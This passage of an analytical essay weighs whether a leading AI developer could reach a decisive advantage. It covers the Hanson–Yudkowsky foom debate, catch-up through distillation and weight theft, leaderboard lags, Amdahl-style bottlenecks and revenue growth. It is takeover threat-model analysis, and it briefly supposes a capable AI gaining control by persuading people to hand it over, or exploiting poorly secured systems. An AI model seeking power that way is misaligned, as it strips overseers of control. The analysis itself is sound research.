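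*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, describes two further parts of Bostrom's case. First, large organisations waste effort because their members pursue their own interests and cover for each other, but an AI project could expand without that waste if all its parts shared one goal. Second, an AI project might keep its secrets better, because copies of an AI might not leave or betray it the way employees do. Even a rival who could watch everything the leader did would need time to change equipment and methods.

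Both points assume that the AI systems are loyal to the project, which is a separate step in the ring argument. Wu also objects that rivals can make breakthroughs too, that the leader may hit a bottleneck while they catch up, and that a defence usually takes less time to build than the means of domination. The last point helps the runner-up a good deal, because it only has to avoid being dominated.

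### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI that rapidly improves itself. They disagreed about whether one project could do this alone, or whether its innovations would leak out and be traded, so that many projects advanced together.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company with a set of tools that help to improve each other. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself. When its costs have fallen far enough, it suddenly expands and dominates most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

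The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen in detail what almost nobody else had, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because a few key insights are rarely enough, and useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

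Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The margin grows when earlier wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms buy inputs from each other. One early form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out all the others. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

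Yudkowsky accepted the list but expected AI to score differently on it. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, and thought Engelbart's tools had scored too low on this. He also doubted that AI systems could share what they learned. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and their later thoughts about apples are in effect in different languages. If the systems also have different designs, each can change its own code far more easily than it can sell the change to the other, so improvements would stay with the system that made them.

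He based this on the AI field of 2008, when researchers were pursuing many incompatible designs. Hanson replied that young technologies always look like that, but that designs then converge, standards settle, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that can share improvements. He also expected AI to need a lot of accumulated human content, which no single project could produce.

Yudkowsky and Hanson may each have been partly right. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thinks Yudkowsky was right about sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing the old ones, and that Hanson was right about content, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people. Language models also offer a way around Yudkowsky's barrier to sharing, because they produce ordinary text. A developer can train its own model on a rival's answers even if the two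 models have nothing in common internally.

In Overcoming Bias' *Selections from my 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky"*, Hanson makes the more general complaint that stories in which one group takes over assume an unrealistic independence, as though a small group could make all the advances it needed while the rest of the world contributed nothing. A reader answered that the danger came from companies like Google, which take from the rest of the world without giving everything back. I think the reader's version is harder to dismiss, because a secretive leader doesn't need to be self-sufficient if it can keep reading its rivals' papers and hiring their staff.

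### How rivals catch up, and what secrecy can stop

Of the ways rivals can catch up, learning from published methods is the easiest to block, because the leader can stop publishing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a race rewards such secrecy. But secrecy protects only future discoveries, since rivals can still use everything already public.

When staff move to a rival developer, they bring knowledge of the leader's methods, including which ones failed. The leader can pay people to stay, or divide the work so that few of them understand all of it. If AI systems do most of the research, even fewer people may know enough to be worth hiring away.

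A rival can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The leader can watch for customers who send suspiciously many questions, and it can stop distillation almost entirely by not selling access to its best model. But it then gives up revenue that would have helped pay for chips.

Shared suppliers, one of the conditions on Hanson's list, also spread progress. If the leader pays a chipmaker to develop a better chip, the chipmaker will want to sell that chip to everyone. To prevent this, the leader would have to buy exclusive rights, buy up the supply or design its own chips. All of these are expensive, and rivals would probably notice.

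A rival could erase most of a lead at once by stealing the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no AI company can currently stop a capable state from stealing them. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means holding off the best-resourced state attackers. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

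Suppose the leader is four months ahead, capability doubles every two weeks, and a rival steals a model that is one month old. By the formula, the theft cuts the capability gap from about 400-fold to 4.5-fold. But the rival still needs the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it, and without them the gap soon widens again.

Of the ways rivals can catch up, independent discovery is the one secrecy does least to prevent. Rivals start from the same published science, and knowing that something works is a useful hint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that diminishing returns make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They add that AI systems that keep finding better training algorithms could offset this.

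Catching up does seem to take much less computation than leading. In the data behind its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scored 150.0. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2 with about one eleventh of the computation (5.8 × 10²⁴ operations). If software improves threefold a year, a reduction of that size should take a little over two years.

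This fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability is called catch-up algorithmic progress, and one pair of models is a poor way to measure it. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Moonshot may have found better methods, learned from other companies' models or done unusually well on the benchmarks in the index, and the scores don't show which. The difference matters for the ring argument because a secretive leader could stop rivals from learning from its models but not from finding better methods.

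### How long leads have lasted

GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

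In some of those changes, a company overtook its own model. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories. Many of the changes are also too small to mean much. At 14 points a year, the index rises about two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty on a single score. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported. Anthropic had not led since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so a company can evidently return to first place after almost two years out of it.

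In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that the leading models were clustering. Epoch's scores from late April 2026 can be used to check this claim. The last column converts the distance from the leader into time, assuming progress of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best scored model | Score | Uncertainty interval | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | 0 |
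| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 | 8.1 |

Sacks's description held up well that spring, when four American developers were within about four points of each other. The gap between the highest and lowest of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had narrowed from 5.3 points in August 2025 to 3.2 by April 2026.

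The one sign of a change since then is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If Anthropic used to improve at the industry's average pace and its rivals still do, it would gain about one point a month on them. The rivals may have sped up too, but nobody has published an equally close study of them.

Open-weight models are the clearest case of catch-up, because anyone can download them and no one can withdraw them. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Those two averages are hard to reconcile, because a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months at the usual pace. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. A lag of four to seven months is a safer estimate than four.

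Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The country has kept its lead, although no single company has stayed in first place for long.

These figures are strong evidence that being ahead does not yet make it easier to get further ahead. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because AI contributed little to AI research for most of the period and the ring argument allows for an initial lead of only a few months. The measurements are mostly useful for choosing a realistic value for L.

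### Models that the public cannot see

All of these lags compare models that outsiders can test. If the leader keeps its best system to itself, the public lag understates the real one. The correction is simple:

real lead = public lead + the leader's delay − the rival's delay

The release delay is the time between having a model and releasing it. Suppose the public lead is four months, the leader waits six months to release and the rival waits one. The real lead is then nine months. At the present pace of doubling, that raises the gap from a factor of 2 to almost 5. If both developers wait equally long, the public lead equals the real lead.

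Developers sometimes have a model for several months before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In 2026, selected partners used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its public release (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no index score for it. Outsiders also could not use the internal model that Anthropic's employees rated highly in informal polls.

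Nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect is. A company may hold back a model because it is expensive to run or because safety tests are unfinished, and its rivals may be doing the same. Developers of open-weight models have less reason to wait, so the effect is probably largest for the lag between open and closed models.

Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it, because they cannot query it. An AI company that is months ahead could therefore use its best model for research and sell an older one, keeping its revenue and most of its secrets. A Planned Obsolescence post proposes preventing this by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance. Outsiders would then know how large the lead was, and distillation would help rivals reduce it. The post also warns that a closer race leaves companies less time for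 safety work.

### Whether one step ahead is enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that AI may improve too gradually for any single step in capability to be decisive. Believers in a decisive lead seem to assume that a developer at some capability level N can dominate everyone at level N−1. But if improvement is gradual, level 30 might easily defeat level 15 but not level 29. Very advanced AI might therefore overpower rivals who had today's systems, while its actual rivals would have something nearly as good.

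The objection works better against the idea of a magic threshold than against the argument that progress could be very fast. If 15 levels are enough for dominance and each level takes a month, the leader needs a 15-month lead, which no developer has had since the index began. If each level takes a week, the leader needs a lead of less than four months.

More generally, if dominance requires a capability gap of G, the lead has to be at least

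L = d × log₂ G

A gap of 400 corresponds to a lead of almost three years if capability doubles every four months, and four months if it doubles every two weeks. Nobody knows what G is, and it may differ for commerce, hacking and war. Wu notes that the United States had the atomic bomb first and still did not gain a dominant position over the Soviet Union.

A single large jump would also defeat the objection. Hanson's list allows for this, since the best competitor wins by a larger margin when success depends on a few crucial choices. There has been little recent sign of such jumps. The frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, and The Decoder notes that each new leader now improves on the last by less than around the time of GPT-4.

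In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo nevertheless argues that gradual progress can produce a single winner. He is responding to a view modeled on the Industrial Revolution, in which growth is continuous, trade and theft spread it among many projects, and coalitions form against the leader. The formula partly supports him, because even smooth growth opens a wide gap if it is fast enough. But it doesn't account for the coalitions, which could pool their chips and researchers or resort to sabotage.

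Fast progress can also hurt the leader, because a rival improving at the same pace catches up quickly once the leader stalls. Suppose the leader has a four-month lead, reaches a 400-fold gap and then hits a limit. If the rival keeps doubling its capability every two weeks, the gap halves every two weeks, falling to about 20-fold after two months and disappearing after four. Unless the leader's rapid progress continues or it manages to stop its rivals, a four-month lead gives it about four months to turn better software into lasting advantages such as factories, weapons or control of the chip supply.

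## What more intelligence can and cannot buy in the physical world

A developer that is ahead in AI still has to turn better software into money, machines or weapons before its rivals catch up. People who expect its power to be unlimited tend to treat this as easy because they assume enough intelligence can produce almost any practical result. Altman has come close to saying so. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes his prediction that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s, after which "we can theoretically have anything else". But even he says this requires energy and good governance as well as intelligence.

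### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what AI could achieve if all goes well, Amodei takes the other conditions more seriously. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how quickly it could get things done.

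He borrows his method from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that can run short when intelligence doesn't:

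- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
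- Human constraints. Laws, trial rules and habits hold back technologies that already work. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators.
- Physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy of computation.

Some of these constraints would hinder a power-seeking developer much more than others. Physical law matters least, because present technology is far from the limits it sets. The human constraints may also be weaker than in Amodei's account, since he assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm people. A developer seeking domination could skip clinical trials, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow at their usual speed.

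Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and AI to gradually find ways around those limits. For example, it might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator. This is a problem for the ring argument, because a leader with a head start of a few months would have its advantage while the limits are greatest.

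### How the slow part sets the pace

A simple formula gives the size of the problem. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can accelerate, and s the factor by which AI accelerates it. If the project used to take one year, the accelerated part now takes p/s years and the rest still takes 1 − p, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can speed up the tasks that take 80% of a project's time, even an infinitely fast AI makes the project only five times as fast, because the remaining 20% still takes as long as before. This is Amdahl's law, the same effect that makes human code review a bottleneck at Anthropic.

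| Share of the work that AI accelerates | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The second row implies that a large lead in AI speed gives a developer only a small lead in laboratory projects. Suppose the leader's AI works 100 times as fast as people and its rival's AI works 10 times as fast. On projects where AI accelerates 80% of the work, the leader is only about 1.35 times as fast as the rival, because neither AI speeds up the other 20%.

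The best reply is that p isn't fixed. A 40-week project might consist of 32 weeks of design and analysis and eight one-week experiments. If an infinitely fast AI does the design and analysis, only the eight weeks of experiments remain, and the project is five times as fast. If the AI also identifies four of the experiments as unnecessary, the project takes four weeks and is ten times as fast. If the remaining four don't depend on each other, the laboratory can run them all at once, and the project takes one week and is 40 times as fast.

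But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the project still takes four weeks no matter how many laboratories the developer has. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is therefore about how many steps must happen in sequence.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold gain in biology

Amodei, who used to work in biology, thinks the field has fewer such steps than it seems. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or intervening in living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

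He gives several reasons to think that smarter researchers would find such tools faster. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small and cheap, so a lack of money probably did not hold them back.

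From this he guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because too many animal experiments and new facilities would have to work the first time. Even a tenfold speedup would require AI to accelerate about 91% of the work, assuming it does that work 100 times as fast as people. A hundredfold speedup would require AI to accelerate at least 99% of the work, even if the AI were infinitely fast.

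The historical evidence is suggestive, but it comes from successes. For every overlooked idea that led to a breakthrough like CRISPR, hundreds of others may have looked equally promising and failed, and researchers could tell them apart only by running experiments.

Amodei makes a good case that more effective drugs would need shorter clinical trials, which seem like the hardest part to speed up. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. However, no trial can be shorter than the time the drug takes to act.

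A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best humans for five to ten years, when nothing would stop it from improving further. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says he expects AI to build more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease. By the formula, he is right if smarter AI only raises s. But if it also raises p by finding experiments that nobody else would have thought of, the commenter has a point.

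If Amodei's tenfold figure is correct and applies from the first day, a leader would make a little over three years of ordinary scientific progress in four months. That would be a valuable lead in most industries, but it would fall far short of world domination, and a rival with slightly worse AI would also be progressing rapidly.

### A simulated ceiling on intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery. Luuk simulated a researcher who tests hypotheses one at a time.

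The researcher starts with 100 hypotheses that might be useful, mixed in some scenarios with up to 900 useless ones. Confirming a useful hypothesis raises a score by an amount that depends on which others the researcher has already confirmed. Some hypotheses can be tested only after others have been confirmed, as in a strategy game's technology tree. Intelligence is represented by β, the probability that the researcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. A test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is.

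If a share r of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance that the next pick is productive is

β + (1 − β)r

A researcher with β = 0.9, Luuk's value for superintelligence, therefore finds the next productive hypothesis faster than one with β = 0.1, his value for a regular researcher, by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r)

When every hypothesis is productive, r is 1 and intelligence makes no difference. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the factor approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9. Luuk calls this factor the intelligence multiplier, and its ceiling is the ratio of the two intelligence levels.

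He ran five levels of intelligence through six scenarios, 100 times each. A test takes 100 units of time in the physical scenarios and one unit in the others. Approval gates are steps where the researcher must wait for authorisation, for example because two people have to sign off.

| Scenario | Time, regular (β = 0.1) | Time, superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
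| Most knowledge already available, 75% duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, little knowledge, approval gates | 146 | 52 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, little knowledge, approval gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk thinks this means believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma. Superintelligence has little to add if the remaining problems are easy, and although it adds a lot if they are hard, hard problems in the physical world require slow tests. The gates also slow the more intelligent researcher most. In the digital scenario, they make it five times slower and the regular researcher only 1.6 times slower, because the more intelligent researcher wastes so little time elsewhere.

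The ceiling of nine, however, comes almost entirely from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for a regular researcher, which he does not derive from measurements of real scientists. With a baseline of 0.0009, the physical scenario without gates gives a multiplier of 82. The model also excludes better ways to run experiments, the main thing Amodei expects from powerful AI. Luuk replies that any new method would also need to be validated by experiment, though he grants that later tests could then become much faster and that his model leaves this out. He adds that parallel experiments give more results per month but often don't bring the decisive result sooner, and that they require money and permission.

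He also acknowledges that the simulation leaves out competition between developers, knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and any way to combine old results into new ones. He describes it as an illustration of his framework, not an empirical model of real AI systems.

Even taken at face value, the results don't rule out a decisive lead. In the physical scenario without gates, the superintelligent researcher needs about as long as ten tests take, and the regular researcher needs about as long as 88. If a test takes a week, the superintelligent researcher finishes in ten weeks and the regular one in 20 months. If a test takes a year, they finish in ten years and 88 years, which is close to Amodei's forecast, though both figures rest on guesses about how much intelligence helps. Luuk argues against a takeoff within minutes or a couple of weeks, but a leader in the ring argument could have months.

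His formula limits the leader's advantage even more when both developers have advanced AI. If the leader's system has β = 0.9 and the runner-up's has 0.8, the leader's advantage is at most 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. Two developers could be far apart on a capability index and still do physical research at nearly the same speed, because both would already be choosing most of their experiments well.

### Capability and power

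A system that can design a power station still needs land, steel and a building permit to build one. Several critics think that talk of superintelligence hides this difference between designing something and being able to build it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who propose in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* to split "intelligence" into capability, which is roughly what a system can do, and power, which is how much it can change the world around it. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems gain real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions.

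In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion, Milton Mueller also rejects the assumption that machine intelligence yields unlimited physical power. Even if he is right that this power has limits, it could still be decisive.

Luuk tries to put the distinction into a formula. He scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, where control means the actions that a system can and may carry out. Its competence, or effect on the world, is then

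IKC + KC + C

With I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2, the total is 0.35. Doubling intelligence (I) raises it to 0.40, while doubling control (C) raises it to 0.70. Control is bound to matter most in Luuk's formula because it appears in every term. He calls the formula an accounting device, and evidence that control matters most in practice has to come from examples. His best example is the ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and uses it to do enormous harm. Another is Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked 2,000 years of later measurements and mathematics.

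The distinction is a much stronger objection to the idea of a lone AI taking over than to the idea of a developer doing so. A frontier company already has money, lawyers, data centres and government customers, and its managers can choose to give its systems access to all of them. Kapoor's "human and institutional choices" may be quite easy to obtain when the people making them want the power.

A very capable system might also gain control that nobody meant to give it, for example by persuading people to hand it over. Luuk thinks organisations can defend against this by dividing authority, so that fooling one person is never enough. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If they are wrong about persuasion, a capable system could gain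 power much more easily than they think.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is about time. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers invent the method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they count most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with widespread adoption still far off.

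Narayanan uses law as an example in his slides for a World Bank conference. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. An AI that does very well on the exam may still be too unreliable for court filings.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of AI and are a poor guide to adoption now. The argument about institutions is less likely to become outdated. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay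 are widely known.

The two argue that an AI system cannot remove the limits on adoption by improving its own design, because those limits are outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That is a large concession, since recursive self-improvement is the first step of the ring argument.

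A leading developer can also start by using its AI in its own organisation, without needing every hospital and law firm to use it. The developer makes the rules there, so adoption can be very fast, as it has been with Claude inside Anthropic. The speed limits apply once the developer needs outsiders, such as customers, electricity companies and planning offices.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor credit as an influence, argues that a country's power depends more on how widely it adopts a major technology than on whether it invented it. Suppose AI doubles the output of every firm that uses it. A country that invents the AI but uses it in only 10% of its economy raises its total output by 10%, while a country that copies it later and uses it in 60% of its economy raises its output by 60%.

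If Ding is right, a developer or state that hoards its best system to protect its lead may give up the larger source of power. His thesis applies better to economic strength over decades than to a technology that one owner can use alone, such as a hacking tool. It therefore counts most against the idea that being first would be enough to make a developer richer than everyone else.

### More code and few extra releases

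Software is a useful test of these arguments because writing it requires no laboratory or raw materials. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of when each developer used AI tools to compare those who took up the tools with similar developers who had not. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved changes to a program. Autocomplete raised activity by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

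Much less of that gain reached users. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The gap was even wider for agents that write code alongside a developer in real time, which raised lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%, according to IT Brew.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of why. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases only 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have been about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. (This takes commits as a fair measure of coding. If AI users simply save their work in smaller pieces, the true gain in coding is smaller and its share of the work is larger.)

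Demirer and colleagues attribute the limited gains from AI to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so the two are strong complements. At that elasticity, if AI and human effort started with equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI effort would raise output by only about 26%.

People also have limited time to use what developers make. The study found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise either. A developer that hopes to turn intelligence into wealth still needs customers with time to use its products.

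This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, but weaker evidence about AGI. The elasticity describes a division of labour in which people still review, test and approve the code. If AI takes over those jobs too, the bottleneck moves or disappears. Most programmers in the study also added AI to their existing habits, while a frontier AI company can reorganise all its work around it. METR's findings at Anthropic concern the progress of AI models rather than software releases, but they suggest that a company close to the technology can gain more from it than the average programmer.

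### Where ideas need few physical inputs

Mathematics is even less constrained by physical bottlenecks than software. A mathematician needs no laboratory, customers or permits, so AI can in principle accelerate nearly all of the work. This is consistent with the rapid progress in mathematics that Dwarkesh Patel described, which has no equivalent in drug development.

Even in mathematics, proofs have to be checked. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians have to read any other proof, so an AI that produces proofs faster than they can read them creates a queue like the one for code review.

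Luuk claims that knowledge requires experiments, with mathematics as the uncontroversial exception. But he points out that a theorem gives nobody control over the physical world until someone builds something with it. In physics, even finding out whether an idea is true can take decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters detected it in 2012.

He also accepts that his argument is weakest for purely digital activities, such as hacking networks or manipulating financial systems. An attacker there can test ideas at computer speed, and in his simulation the superintelligent researcher finishes the digital scenario about 90 times sooner than the physical one. He worries especially about dangerous equipment that already exists behind a single layer of authorisation, because an attacker who gets past it doesn't have to invent or build anything. A leader only a few months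 ahead would have good reason to try such shortcuts before trying to invent new technology faster than everyone else. Whether they work depends a great deal on how well other people have secured their systems.

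## Whether one developer could outgrow the world economy

A developer that used hacking or threats to gain power would invite retaliation, so getting rich might be safer. It could sell AI labour, or use it to run its own businesses, and spend the proceeds on chips, robots and power stations that let it produce still more. If it grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone.

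Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats outgrowing the world economy as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage. It is mostly about countries, but an appendix considers whether a single company could do the same and finds the idea unlikely yet "surprisingly plausible".

### How long it would take

Anthropic is a convenient test case because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which comes to about $68 billion a year. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, Anthropic's sales are roughly 0.06% of it.

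OpenAI is somewhat smaller. Its annualised revenue in September was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. Investors had estimated about $70 billion by adding a reported 70% rise to an earlier estimate of $40 billion.

Let r be the ratio of the developer's output to everyone else's, and g the factor by which that ratio grows each year. The developer has half of world output when r reaches 1, so

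years needed = log(1/r) / log(g)

| Growth of the ratio per year | Years to half of world output, from $68 billion | Years to half, from $28 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Threefold | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 4.6-fold (Anthropic's third-quarter pace) | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Tenfold | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Tenfold growth is possible. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

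The last column adjusts revenue to value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. World output is measured in value added so that a chip isn't counted once in the chipmaker's sales and again in the price of the AI that runs on it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $10 billion in the third quarter. If all of that went to other firms, Anthropic's value added was at most $7 billion, an annual rate of $28 billion.

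That correction cuts the starting share by more than half but adds less than a year to any of the timetables with threefold or faster growth, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether g stays high.

Anthropic's revenue growth is already slowing, from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If a company's revenue grew tenfold in the first year, 3.2-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third, and kept slowing so that each year's factor was the square root of the one before, its total growth would never exceed 100-fold. Its share of world output would level off a little above 5%, which would be astonishing for one company but far from a majority.

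If Anthropic's growth kept slowing as sharply as it did between those two quarters, its revenue would level off near $90 billion a year, but two quarters are far too few to support a forecast. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for the company's coding product is close to saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth is probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

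The size of the market also limits how much one developer could grow. If wages make up about half of world income, a company that took over every job on Earth at current pay would earn only about half of world output. Many of those jobs involve lifting, building and driving, which software can't do without machines.

### Who keeps the gain

A company can create a lot of value and keep little of it. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a piece of work that costs the leading developer $5 in computing. If no other AI can do the work, the developer can charge close to $100. If a rival can do it at a cost of $8, the developer has to charge less than $8, and the customer keeps more than $92 of the value. The developer's profit then depends on its cost advantage over the rival, and hardly at all on how valuable the work is.

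Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports signs of price competition. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and OpenAI had cut one flagship model's price by a factor of five in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

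The investment research firm Morningstar found that the price of having AI process a certain amount of text at a fixed level of performance has fallen 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents now. Usage would have to grow 34-fold for revenue from that level of performance to stay the same.

But that is a price per token, the short piece of text companies bill by, and customers want finished tasks. An AI agent that plans, checks and retries may use far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once. If tokens become 34 times cheaper, a task that takes ten times as many is still 3.4 times cheaper, but one that takes 50 times as many costs almost 50% more than before.

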